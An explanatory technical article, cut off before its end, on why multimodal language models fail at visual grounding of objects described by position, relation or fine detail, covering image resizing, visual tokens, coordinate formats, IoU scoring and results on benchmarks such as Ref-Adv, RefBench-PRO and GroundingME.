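# Why multimodal language models fail to find objects described by position, relation or fine detail

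## How a multimodal model finds a described object

Visual grounding is the task of linking a phrase to the part of an image it describes. The model's answer is a point, a box or a mask (the exact set of pixels the object occupies). The phrase is usually a referring expression, which should pick out exactly one object, such as "the cup left of the plate". *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) surveys the field and its uses, which range from robot control to software agents that click through web pages and desktop programs. A single grounding error can stall such an agent's whole task.

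Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, are now used alongside older specialised systems to find described objects. They can usually find "the dog" in a photograph, but they fail far more often when the target (the described object) is tiny, sits among others of its kind, or differs from them only in colour, pose or position.

A model might be asked to find "the small red mug to the left of the laptop" in a photograph of a desk with a laptop and five mugs. The laptop is the reference object, which the phrase uses to locate the target. The other four mugs are same-class distractors. Three of them match all but one part of the description: a large red mug and a small blue mug to the left of the laptop, and a small red mug to its right. The fourth is white and also on the right.

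### From pixels to coordinates

If the photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, most models receive a smaller version. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models gives code that computes the reduced size, with default limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer edge and 1,568 visual tokens (the vectors through which the language model receives the image). A reduction to 1,120 by 840 pixels fits those limits and keeps the arithmetic simple. It shrinks the target mug from 200 pixels across to 56, and a much smaller object might lose the detail that identifies it.

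The model then cuts the image into square patches. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, each patch is 14 pixels wide, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so the desk photograph becomes a grid of 80 by 60, or 4,800 patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, using a position code to mark the patch's place in the image. Developers usually start from an encoder that learned to match whole images with their captions. That training rewards the encoder for encoding that a photograph contains red mugs and a laptop, but much less for encoding where each mug is.

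The connector, a small network, then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model expects. In Qwen2.5-VL it also merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one visual token, which leaves 1,200 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. The target mug fills four tokens if its edges line up with the grid and touches nine if they don't. Other systems use different grids. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 32 by 32 patches, and *GroundAnything* (2026) describes a model that accepts at most 4,096 patches and merges them into 1,024 tokens.

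The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the request as one sequence, and produces its answer one token at a time. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, write this as

$$p(w_o \mid w_V, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, w_V, w_T)$$

where $w_V$ stands for the visual tokens, $w_T$ for the text of the request, and $w_{<t}$ for whatever the model has already written.

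The order of the sequence matters because most language models use causal attention, so a token's vector can draw only on tokens that come before it. Developers commonly put the image before the question (Anthropic recommends this order for Claude), so the question can't affect the visual tokens' vectors. The vision encoder has no access to the question either. The model therefore has to encode all five mugs and the laptop, with their colours and positions, before the words "small red mug" can have any influence, and later tokens have to retrieve the right mug from these encodings.

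Finally, the model writes a box as four numbers for its left, top, right and bottom edges. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the Qwen3-VL models use a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, so the right answer for the mug might be "350, 500, 400, 567". Their predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, used pixel positions, which for the same mug would be "392, 420, 448, 476". Those positions refer to the shrunken image. In the original photograph the mug's left edge is at pixel 1,400, so a tester who doesn't convert the positions will mark a correct answer as a miss. In *GUI-Primitives*, a test on computer screenshots, Jahin and Parvez (2026) found that three commercial providers silently shrink large images. To correct for this, Jahin and Parvez resized the images themselves and scaled the answers back, which affected 1,297 of 1,581 items for Claude Sonnet on another screenshot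 test.

When a multimodal model is trained to write positions as text, the usual loss depends only on the probability it gave to the correct token. If the correct number is 350, a confident 351 is therefore penalized as much as a confident 900. Detectors are trained with losses that shrink as the predicted box gets closer to the correct one. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, blame much of the imprecision of multimodal models on this mismatch between loss and distance. Their own model, Rex-Omni, has 1,000 dedicated coordinate tokens, so a box takes four tokens instead of the 15 needed with ordinary digits and separators. A later stage of training rewards geometric accuracy directly. It is unsettled whether dedicated tokens work better than digits. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite evidence in favour of digits, perhaps because a language model already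 has some knowledge of numerical order from text, but note that nobody has compared the two in depth.

A model can indicate an object without writing its coordinates as numbers. Some models emit a special token, and a separate module decodes that token's vector into a box or mask. *VGent* (2025) lists LISA, an early mask-producing model, among these. *VGent* takes candidate boxes from a detector and has the model select among them. *Jag* (2026) computes the box directly from the model's final internal vector at the last position of the input. In mark prompting, also called Set-of-Mark, another program draws numbered marks on the candidate objects, and the model answers with a mark's number.

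### What has to go right

For the model to return the correct mug, all of this has to hold:

- The detail survives the shrinking and merging, so that the red glaze and the mug's size are still there to find.
- The five mugs stay apart inside the model, each with its own features and its own place.
- The model matches the colour to the right mug. If "red" drifts to a neighbour, the small blue mug becomes a candidate.
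- The model finds the laptop, although nobody asked for it.
- It works out "left" by comparing two positions. A mistake here leads to the small red mug on the right.
- It returns the mug and not the laptop. The phrase names both, and only the grammar shows which one the user wants.

Small weaknesses add up because the answer depends on every condition. If each of the six conditions held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the answer would be right about 74 percent of the time.

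A network need not meet these demands of the task in six separate steps, but some ordering does appear in real models. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) studied three open models with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see whether they change the answer. When two objects swapped places in the picture, the copied values that restored the original answer were in the visual tokens in early layers, in the words naming the objects in middle layers, and in the final token in late layers.

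In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found that, in two model families, the visual tokens covering an object determine how far the predicted bounding box extends, while the arrangement of content within those limits hardly matters. Naming an object and locating it depended on largely different attention heads (the units that move information between tokens). This would help explain how a model can recognise a mug and still draw a poor box around it.

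### Scoring the answer

For boxes the standard measure is IoU, intersection over union. If $P$ is the predicted region and $G$ the true one,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

The IoU score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and tests usually count a box as correct above 0.5. In the original photograph, the mug's true box is 200 by 200 pixels, an area of 40,000. If the predicted box is the same size but 50 pixels too far right, the two boxes share 30,000 pixels and their union is 50,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the answer counts as correct. At 70 pixels too far right, the shared area falls to 26,000 and the union grows to 54,000, so the IoU is 0.48 and the answer counts as wrong. Those 70 pixels are about 20 in the shrunken image, less than the width of one visual token. The same 70-pixel error on a laptop of 1,200 by 900 pixels would still score 0.89.

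Point-in-box accuracy is less strict about shape. A predicted point $(x, y)$ counts as correct if $x_1 \le x \le x_2$ and $y_1 \le y \le y_2$, where the four bounds are the edges of the true box. This metric suits screen agents, because a click anywhere on a button works.

For masks, researchers usually report mean IoU, which is the IoU of each predicted mask averaged over all expressions. This average doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong objects or outlined the right ones poorly. A model that returns three perfect masks and two on the wrong objects has a mean IoU of 0.6, and so does a model that finds the right object all five times but produces masks with an IoU of only 0.6 each.

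The first of those models makes selection errors and the second makes localization errors. A well-fitted box around the small blue mug is a selection error because the model has marked the wrong object. The box that slipped 70 pixels is a localization error because it belongs to the right mug but fits it poorly. A box on bare desk is also a localization error. All three score below 0.5, so a table of accuracies doesn't distinguish them, yet a sharper image might correct the slipped box without helping with the selection error.

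To tell the two apart, a tester needs the outlines of the distractors too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InstanceBench*, a test in which every image holds at least four objects of the target's kind, compare each predicted mask $P$ with every annotated object $G_i$ of that kind:

$$s(P, G_i) = \frac{|P \cap G_i|}{\sqrt{|P|\,|G_i|}}$$

They assign the prediction to the object with the highest score, if that score is at least 0.10 and exceeds the second-highest by at least 0.05. Treated as masks, the slipped box and the mug score 26,000 / 40,000 = 0.65, so the prediction still counts as the right mug, badly outlined. Their "identity error" category includes predictions that don't clearly match any object as well as confirmed switches to another object, so it is wider than selection error in the sense used here.

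Jahin and Parvez sort predictions on screenshots into target, distractor, neither and invalid. "Neither" means only that the point missed both the target and the designated distractor. On a crowded screen, it may still have landed on another button.

### Detectors, mask models and general models

Grounding DINO (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known detector that accepts text. One network processes the image and another the text, and the two exchange information from early on. The detector then compares more than 10,000 image positions with the words of the prompt, keeps the 900 that best match any word, and refines each into a box with a score. For a referring expression, the answer is the box with the highest score. The words therefore shape the search from the start, which they cannot do in the usual multimodal design.

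Such detectors handle language poorly. Jiang and colleagues show that Grounding DINO, when prompted with "red apple", drew boxes around every apple in a picture. The detector can select an image position because it matches a single word of the prompt. If the prompt is "the mug left of the laptop", that selection step doesn't check whether the mug is left of the laptop.

SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every object that fits it. Given "red mug" and an image of the desk with three red mugs, it should return three masks. It was not designed for long referring expressions, and the paper suggests pairing it with a multimodal language model that shortens the request to a noun phrase and then filters the masks. *SAM3-I* (2025) points out that this shortening can remove the details that distinguish the target, and trains a version of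 SAM 3 that takes the full instruction.

The other kind of model takes a whole referring expression and returns one mask. Li and colleagues tested 22 model versions of this kind. General multimodal models don't draw masks, so the researchers used SAM 3 to convert these models' boxes into masks. In a separate test, they gave the models the candidate objects and asked them only to choose one, which measures selection alone.

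The boundaries are less firm than the labels suggest. The Qwen Team used Grounding DINO to help label training images for Qwen3-VL. Nor does general language ability guarantee a better score. Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, ran several models on the same long, mostly spatial expressions and counted boxes with an IoU above 0.5:

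| Model | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Detector with text input | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | General multimodal model | 67.0% |
| MGA-Net | Built for referring expressions | 62.9% |
| OWL-ViT | Detector, given only the object's name | 56.3% |
| LLaVA | General multimodal model | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | General multimodal model | 30.1% |

The detector's lead overstates its ability, because the testers discarded every box whose label did not match the target before taking the highest-scoring one. On the desk photograph, their code would have ruled out the laptop for the detector. OWL-ViT received only the object's name, such as "mug", and none of the description, yet it was still right more than half the time. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model used the relation.

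### When only the wording carries the relation

The desk photograph shows the mug to the left of the laptop. It also shows many other relations, such as those between mugs and between each mug and the edge of the desk. Only the wording of the request specifies which relation matters and which of the two objects the user wants, and this is what "a relation stated only in text" means here. "The laptop to the right of the small red mug" describes the same two objects in the same arrangement, but the correct answer is now the laptop.

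Developers train models on phrases that describe an object by its position relative to another, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives "the cup to the left of the laptop" as an example from its training data. Models also respond to changes in wording. When Li and colleagues replaced an expression with one for another object of the same kind in the same image, 90 to 94 percent of predictions moved toward the newly described object. Neglect of the text therefore can't explain most failures. But the two expressions could differ in any cue, including colour, so the result is only weak evidence about how models handle relation words.

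A stricter test keeps the image the same and changes only the relation. Song and colleagues swap the two objects in the question, so "Is X to the left or right of Y?" becomes "Is Y to the left or right of X?" and the correct answer flips. Jahin and Parvez keep the reference object and change the relation, for instance from "left" to "right", so that the target is a different control. A model that always favours the most conspicuous object gets one version right and the other wrong.

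## What harder tests show about current models

For about a decade, researchers have measured visual grounding mainly on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, three sets of short descriptions of objects in everyday photographs. By 2025 the best models found the right object for more than 90 percent of these descriptions. *EGM* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 90.5 percent for the largest Qwen3-VL model, which has 235 billion parameters. The smallest, with 2 billion, averages 84.2 percent, about six points lower despite being roughly a hundredth the size.

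### Why 90 percent was easy to reach

Descriptions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ average 3.6 words, and those in RefCOCOg average 8.4. Most of the photographs contain few objects that could be confused with the target. If the desk in the earlier example held one mug instead of five, a model could find "the small red mug to the left of the laptop" from the word "mug" alone.

In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the wording a model needs. When they replaced every description with "the one", Qwen2.5-VL-72B still marked the intended object in 35 to 39 percent of cases, using only the picture and perhaps some memory of similar photographs from its training. When they shuffled the words of the original descriptions, its accuracy on RefCOCO fell only from 92.7 to 82.8 percent. "Mug left of laptop" and "laptop left of mug" contain the same words, so a model that succeeds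 on scrambled text can't be relying on the relation.

Longer descriptions didn't solve the problem. Those in Ref-L4, a newer dataset, average 24.2 words, yet some models still scored close to 90 percent. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to keyword matching. A long description often includes a class name that fits only one object in the image, which makes the rest redundant. Older detectors scored much lower on Ref-L4, though. *RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grounding DINO scored 86.6 percent on the RefCOCO sets and 41.8 percent on Ref-L4.

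### Ref-Adv and RefBench-PRO

Dong and colleagues built Ref-Adv around "hard distractors", objects of the same class as the target that fit part of the description but not all of it. If the target were a small red mug, a large red mug and a small blue mug on the same desk would both qualify. They chose photographs with at least three objects of the target's class and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the two most alike. GPT-4o then listed what separates that pair from the other objects and what separates the two from each other, and wrote a description using only as many of those features as were needed to identify the target. Three annotators checked each description, and only the 18.7 percent that all three accepted went into the dataset. People wrote another part of the dataset by hand.

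The finished set has 5,000 targets, and about one description in five contains a negation. Its images have 4.0 distractors on average, the same as in RefCOCO, where a minority of crowded pictures raises the average. The two sets differ in how closely the distractors resemble the target.

On Ref-Adv, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.3 percent, and 41.5 percent when the words were scrambled. GPT-4o had the best score in the main comparison, 63.7 percent, using mark prompting and writing out its reasoning first. It may have had an advantage because it also helped write the descriptions.

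One of the checks on Ref-Adv is less convincing. Dong and colleagues deleted a single detail from each description, reasoning that a description with no unnecessary details should then stop working. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv and by 4.7 on RefCOCO. But if every detail were necessary, the shortened description would fit at least two objects, and a model guessing between them would lose about half of its correct answers, or some 29 points. The actual drop was much smaller, so Ref-Adv probably still has many shortcuts.

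Dong and colleagues also released 1,142 of the items for public use. According to *FORUM* (2026), 40 percent of these contain a negation, about twice the share in the full set, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. By February 2026 the best score on the public items was 68.0 percent, from Qwen3.5-397B. That was only 0.7 points higher than the score of the 27-billion-parameter version, though the larger model is about 15 times the size. On images with seven or more distractors, the larger model's score fell to 56.6 percent.

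RefBench-PRO uses crowded, high-resolution photographs and gives a separate score for each kind of description. It has 1,000 descriptions in each of six groups:

- attributes
- position relative to other kinds of object
- relations among objects of the same kind
- relations that run through several objects
- descriptions that need common sense because they don't name the object
- descriptions that fit nothing in the image

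Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the descriptions, an automatic check removed those that fit more than one object, and ten annotators corrected the sample that became the test.

The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 71.4 percent on the five groups that have a target, compared with 89.9 percent on the RefCOCO sets. That gap overstates the difference in difficulty, because Gao and colleagues average accuracy over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, so a loose box around the right object scores lower than it would on RefCOCO.

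Comparisons within RefBench-PRO are safer. From the easiest to the hardest items, average accuracy fell by 25.6 points as targets got smaller, by 20.8 points as the number of same-class distractors grew, and by 10.9 points as descriptions chained together more reference objects. Strict IoU thresholds probably account for part of the drop on small targets, because the same error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small box.

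### How GroundingME works

GroundingME dates from December 2025 and has 1,005 items. Li and colleagues took most of the images from SA-1B, a large collection of detailed photographs. For these images, one program listed the kinds of object in each picture, Grounding DINO drew boxes around the objects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash described each one. For the tiniest targets, they used images up to about 8,000 pixels wide and drew the boxes by hand.

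Annotators then removed any target that had fewer than three objects of its kind in the image or filled more than half the image. They corrected the boxes and rewrote the descriptions so that each description fitted exactly one object, or none in the rejection category.

| Category | Items | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 204 | Appearance, component, text, state | A boat with "1-1-03" on its hull |
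| Spatial | 300 | Relationship, counting | A flag with five more flags to its right |
| Limited | 300 | Occlusion, small objects | A girl 98 pixels wide in a photograph 7,680 pixels wide |
| Rejection | 201 | A false detail of appearance, component, text or state | A child in black trousers, when the only similar child wears blue shorts |

The median description is 40 words long. Excluding the very large images, the median image contains at least seven objects of the target's class. The median target covers 1 percent of the image, and a quarter of targets cover less than 0.16 percent. The target mug in the desk photograph covers 0.33 percent.

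### Results from December 2025

Li and colleagues tested 25 models and, where possible, switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-VL-235B scored highest, at 45.1 percent, followed by ByteDance's commercial model Seed-1.6-Vision, at 42.6 percent. Most others scored between 10 and 40 percent. These totals include the rejection items, on which Qwen3-VL-235B scored zero. It answered 56 percent of the 804 items that have a target correctly.

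The Qwen3-VL family shows how model size affects results on the different kinds of item. The 30B and 235B models use only about 3 and 22 billion of their parameters at a time.

| Qwen3-VL model | Relationship | Counting | State | Small objects | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 11.3% | 12.0% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 21.1% |
| 4B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 38.5% | 48.7% | 33.9% |
| 8B | 32.7% | 20.0% | 42.3% | 16.0% | 31.0% |
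| 30B | 38.0% | 22.0% | 38.5% | 52.0% | 35.7% |
| 32B | 61.3% | 33.3% | 55.8% | 7.3% | 39.5% |
| 235B | 62.7% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 35.3% | 45.1% |

Relationship scores rise steeply with model size, while counting improves less and stays far behind. State, which covers what an object is doing or what condition it is in, is the weakest of the four discriminative subcategories at every size. It has only about 50 items, so a single score could be off by more than ten points, but state is unlikely to come last in all six models by chance. Seed-1.6-Vision is an exception, scoring 63.5 percent on state and only 36.0 percent on text.

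The 4B model found 48.7 percent of the small objects and the 32B model found 7.3 percent, although the 32B model did better on everything else in the table. Li and colleagues don't explain why.

Some failures on small objects are localization errors. The girl in the example above is 98 pixels wide, or about 13 units on Qwen3-VL's scale of 0 to 1,000. A box of the right size placed five units too far to one side has an IoU of 0.44 and fails. Li and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tools for cropping and enlarging the image. Its box for this girl covered most of her but was far too large, with an IoU of about 0.24. The model scored 7.3 percent on small objects, and they attribute much of this low score to boxes with slightly wrong positions and sizes.

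Coordinate formats also distort comparisons between companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1 percent on Ref-Adv, 20.7 percent on GroundingME and 9.6 percent on RefBench-PRO, a spread too wide for difficulty alone to explain. Li and colleagues found that Gemini did better when asked for vertical coordinates before horizontal ones, and used that order for its score. They left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 out of the main table because no format they tried produced usable boxes. A low score for a commercial model on these tests is therefore weak evidence that it chose the wrong object.

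### Thinking mode and choosing among 16 answers

Li and colleagues then switched thinking mode on for seven models, and all seven improved. They report a smallest gain of 4.7 points in their text, but their tables show gains from 1.9 points for GLM-4.5V to 7.4 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

The overall gains hide larger changes, both up and down, in individual categories. With thinking, Qwen3-VL-235B's score rose from 49.7 to 73.7 percent on spatial items but fell from 69.6 to 65.2 percent on discriminative items and from 54.0 to 45.0 percent on limited ones. Extra text can't restore visual detail that never reached the language model. The 24-point gain therefore suggests that, on many spatial items, the model already had the visual information it needed but failed to use it. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL is a separately trained model, however, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of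 thinking.

Li and colleagues also drew 16 answers per item from the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B. A judge model compared the answers in pairs, kept the one with the better reasoning, and repeated this until one was left. With the same Qwen model as judge, accuracy rose from an average of 49.8 percent to 54.3 percent. When that judge was given only the final boxes, the gain shrank from 4.5 points to 2.4.

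DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that couldn't see the images, still produced a gain of 2.9 points as judge. About two thirds of that came from the rejection items, where accuracy rose from 5.7 to 15.4 percent. One published example suggests how. The model being judged was asked to find a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the child in the picture wears short sleeves and blue shorts. In one answer, the model noted both mismatches and reported that nothing fitted. In another, it noted them, supposed that the description might be mistaken, and drew a box around the child anyway. A judge doesn't need to see the picture to tell which answer followed the instructions.

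### Descriptions that fit nothing

Models rarely refused the false descriptions in the rejection items. The prompt required every detail to be accurate and specified what to output if no object matched. Even so, 16 of the 25 models never refused a false description with thinking off. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 7.0 percent. People who sorted 100 descriptions into true and false were right 91 percent of the time.

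Models fail to reject descriptions that match nothing in the image partly because they tend to draw a box for any description. In RefBench-PRO's rejection group, Qwen3-VL-8B declined to draw a box for 15.8 percent of the descriptions. When Gao and colleagues asked only whether the object was present, it answered correctly 64.2 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 3.1 to 55.1 percent. Both models still made many errors on the simpler question, so they often failed to detect the mismatch as well.

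Li and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too few false descriptions in training. They altered true descriptions from RefCOCOg to make false ones, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on five mixtures of the two. Training on two false descriptions for every true one raised refusals on GroundingME from 0 to 27.9 percent. The same model refused 97.3 percent of new false descriptions made from RefCOCOg, so most of what it learned did not carry over to GroundingME's harder images.

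With that mixture, the training also lowered accuracy on the items that do have a target, from 38.8 percent to about 25 percent. Excessive refusal can't fully explain the drop. When the training data had only one false description for every eight true ones, the model refused just 3.5 percent of GroundingME's false descriptions, yet its accuracy on the other items still fell by about six points. Further training on RefCOCOg's easier pictures may have done some of the harm. A run with only true descriptions would have shown whether it did, but the five mixtures didn't include one.

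In November 2026, *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* reported a similar trade-off in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. On one part of gRefCOCO, a version of RefCOCO that adds descriptions that match no object or several, light retraining raised the model's score on no-target items from 27.2 to 89.4 but lowered its score on single-target items from 90.4 to 73.9. Both scores rose on RoboRefIt, a dataset made for robots, so learning to say that nothing matches a description doesn't always make a model worse at finding objects.

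### Newer tests and models

In *ReferFlow* (October 2026), Gao, Fang and colleagues wrote that models were close to the maximum score on many of the early tests, and they introduced a harder one. They split each complex description into ordered steps, such as finding the laptop and then the mug to its left, and asked more than 20 models to mark the right objects at every step. The models struggled to do this consistently, a weakness that a test can miss if it checks only the final box.

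There is little evidence on the strongest commercial models. In September 2026, *GroundAnything* reported average scores on the RefCOCO sets of 77.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 75.2 for the small Qwen3-VL-4B, using a measure that rewards tight boxes and so runs lower than ordinary accuracy. The gap was much wider on the "unseen" part of RefSpatial, which tests whether a model can point to places described in spatial terms. There, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9 percent and Qwen3-VL-4B 27.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra might therefore do much better than the top score of 45.1 percent on GroundingME, which tested models from 2025. The main results in *GroundAnything* don't cover Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.

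### Sorting the failures by cause

To find out why models fail, Zhan and colleagues collected cases from the RefCOCO sets in which InternVL-3-8B, an open model, drew a box with an IoU below 0.5. They showed three commercial models each picture with the true and predicted boxes drawn on it, and had each model choose one of five causes for the failure.

| Cause | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
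| Complex wording, with several similar objects | 62.8% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| Ambiguous image, with simple wording | 35.9% | 21.7% | 17.9% |
| Small object | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Error in the dataset's own answer | 0.6% | 11.0% | 27.6% |
| Other | 0.3% | 17.5% | 7.5% |

On average, the judges attributed 52.8 percent of failures to complex wording when there were similar candidates. All three made this the most common cause, but they differed widely on the other causes. GPT-4 attributed almost no failures to errors in the dataset, while Gemini 3 Pro attributed more than a quarter to them. If Gemini 3 Pro is right, dataset errors account for about 3 of the 10 points that separate InternVL-3-8B from a perfect score. The judges' reliability on this task is also doubtful, since GPT-5 itself scored only 40.1 percent on the same datasets, perhaps partly because of coordinate formats.

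The leading category also combines two conditions, complex wording and similar objects, so it can't show which caused the failure. Zhan and colleagues think the wording is the more likely cause. They point out that small and large models in a family have nearly the same vision encoder, and that the 78B version of InternVL-3 solved 42.6 percent of the complex cases that the 8B version had failed. But any other model would solve some of those cases, because Zhan and colleagues selected them on the basis that the 8B version had failed them.

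Their proposed remedy, training small models to reason before answering, had mixed results. It raised the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B from 87.8 to 91.4 percent on the RefCOCO sets, but most of the gain vanished when they suppressed the written reasoning. The 4B model kept 3.5 of the 3.8 points it gained without written reasoning.

The tiny share for small objects reflects the choice of dataset. The smallest targets in RefCOCO are about 105 pixels across, in photographs of typically around 590 by 480 pixels, so even they cover roughly 4 percent of the picture. The median target in GroundingME covers a quarter as much of its image.

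## Small objects: detail lost before the model can use it

Qwen3-VL models scored between 7 and 52 percent on GroundingME's small objects, and larger models did not consistently score higher. A model can fail on a tiny target because it attends to the right place but has too little detail there to recognise the object. More pixels or visual tokens help with this problem. A model can also fail because it never finds the right place, which requires a better search.

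### How an object shrinks below one token

Suppose a photograph measures 7,680 by 3,840 pixels and contains a mug 21 pixels wide and 21 pixels high. The software first shrinks the photograph to a width of 1,568 pixels, the default limit for Claude models. The mug's new width is

$$21 \times \frac{1568}{7680} \approx 4.3 \text{ pixels}$$

Resizing reduces the mug from 441 pixels to about 18. Each new pixel blends about 24 old ones, so any feature narrower than 4.9 original pixels mixes with whatever is next to it. If the handle was 3 pixels wide, simple averaging makes every new pixel that contains it at least 39 percent background, and no later step can recover the handle from these pixels.

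If the shrunken mug lies inside a single visual token of 28 by 28 pixels, it fills

$$\frac{4.29^2}{784} \approx 2.3\%$$

of that token's area. The same vector also has to represent the desk around it. The mug's share of the vector need not be 2.3 percent, because an encoder can give a conspicuous object more weight than its area would suggest. But the encoder can't use the question to favour this mug over the grain of the desk.

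### What tiling and native resolution change

Some models cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how InternVL3 uses tiles 448 pixels wide, with 256 tokens each, plus a thumbnail of the whole image. If the whole photograph were shrunk to fit one tile, the mug would be 1.2 pixels wide. InternVL3 allows at most 12 tiles, and the largest grid that fits this photograph's shape is four by two, or 1,792 by 896 pixels. The mug is then 4.9 pixels wide, hardly better than the 4.3 pixels above, and the image takes 2,304 tokens, including the thumbnail.

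Native-resolution encoders, such as the one in Qwen2.5-VL, accept images of many sizes and produce more tokens for larger ones. At full size, the photograph would need about 37,500 tokens instead of 1,568, and the mug would still fill only 56 percent of one token. Attention compares tokens with one another, so the computation it needs grows even faster than the number of tokens. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) point out in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* that multiplying the resolution by $\alpha$ in each direction multiplies the number of tokens by $\alpha^2$ and the attention computation by $\alpha^4$. Here $\alpha$ is 4.9, so attention needs about 576 times as much computation. Even native-resolution models therefore limit the number of pixels and shrink larger images.

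Ge and colleagues measured how image resolution affects accuracy on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in photographs. When they reduced each image to about a seventeenth of its pixels, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 48 to 59 percent. The two Qwen models among them scored 79 to 84 percent at full resolution. Adding an enlarged crop of the correct region raised accuracy to 91 to 95 percent at every resolution. At full resolution, the crop added 11 to 15 points even though it contained no new pixels, so missing pixels can't be the only problem.

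### Sharpness, size, clutter and location

Small objects in photographs also tend to be less sharp and to have more clutter around them, which makes it hard to tell what causes the errors. In TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, the smallest fifth of the targets appeared with an average of 14.9 other pieces of text in the image, compared with 7.6 for the largest fifth. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore varied one factor at a time in an early study, *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They drew numbers on a white background and asked five open models to read them.

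To vary sharpness, the researchers shrank a number and enlarged it again, so it kept its size but lost detail. Scores rose steeply as the font size at which the digits were drawn increased to about 8, then levelled off. All five models had the same threshold, which was also roughly the size at which the researchers themselves could read the digits.

To vary size, they enlarged digits drawn at that threshold by up to 5.5 times without adding detail. Most of the models still read the larger digits better. The exception was Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on some 25 million text-reading examples and read small digits about as well as large ones.

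Clutter and location also affected accuracy. With up to nine other numbers in the image, Qwen-VL-Chat still read the requested one perfectly at font size 12, but lost 10 points at font size 8. It was nearly perfect at most locations in the image, but scored 58 points lower at its worst location than at its best.

Oddly, four of the five models read a number better when a vertical border between patches ran through it than when it lay inside a single patch, likely because a divided number gets two tokens instead of one. Horizontal borders, which cut every digit in half, helped only LLaVA-1.5.

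These models are several generations old, and reading digits on a white background is much easier than finding a mug on a crowded desk. But work on newer models supports the finding that the same pixels become more useful when they occupy more tokens.

### Seeing the detail or finding the place

In a 2025 study, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues moved to real photographs. They grouped TextVQA questions by how much of the image the answer's text covers: less than 0.5 percent (small), 0.5 to 5 percent (medium), and 5 percent or more (large). They then cropped a square around that text, enlarged it to the model's input size, and gave the model both the crop and the whole image.

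| Model | Small text, image only | Small text, with crop | Large text, image only | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% | 69.6% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

Cropping helped most when the text was small. With crops, four of the five models scored higher on small text than on large text, so the small text was not inherently harder to read. This is good evidence that presentation size causes errors. But the researchers made the crops from the known location of the answer, so the models no longer had to search for it. The gains could therefore come from seeing the text more clearly, from not having to search, or from both.

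To separate these, they examined where four of the models directed their attention. Some image regions attract attention whatever the question, so they divided the attention each region received for the actual question by the attention it received when the model was asked for a general description. They then added up this relative attention inside the correct box and compared it with the average for all boxes of the same size:

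$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\text{relative attention inside the correct box}}{\text{average over boxes of the same size}}$$

The ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues concluded that the models mostly found the right place but failed to make out the detail.

However, the ratio is a lenient test of location. It shows that the correct region received more attention than a typical region, but the model may still be unable to draw a box around it. Ge and colleagues asked newer models to draw that box. When the images had a seventeenth of their original pixels, the boxes covered the target for only 19 to 62 percent of questions. Locating the target is therefore also a serious problem at that level of shrinking.

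### Enlarging pixels the model already has

Ge and colleagues also split the benefit of a crop into its parts. They collected 2,753 cases in which a model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly after receiving a crop of the right region. For each case, they looked for the cheapest second look that would fix the error:

1. reuse the visual tokens that the first look had produced for the region
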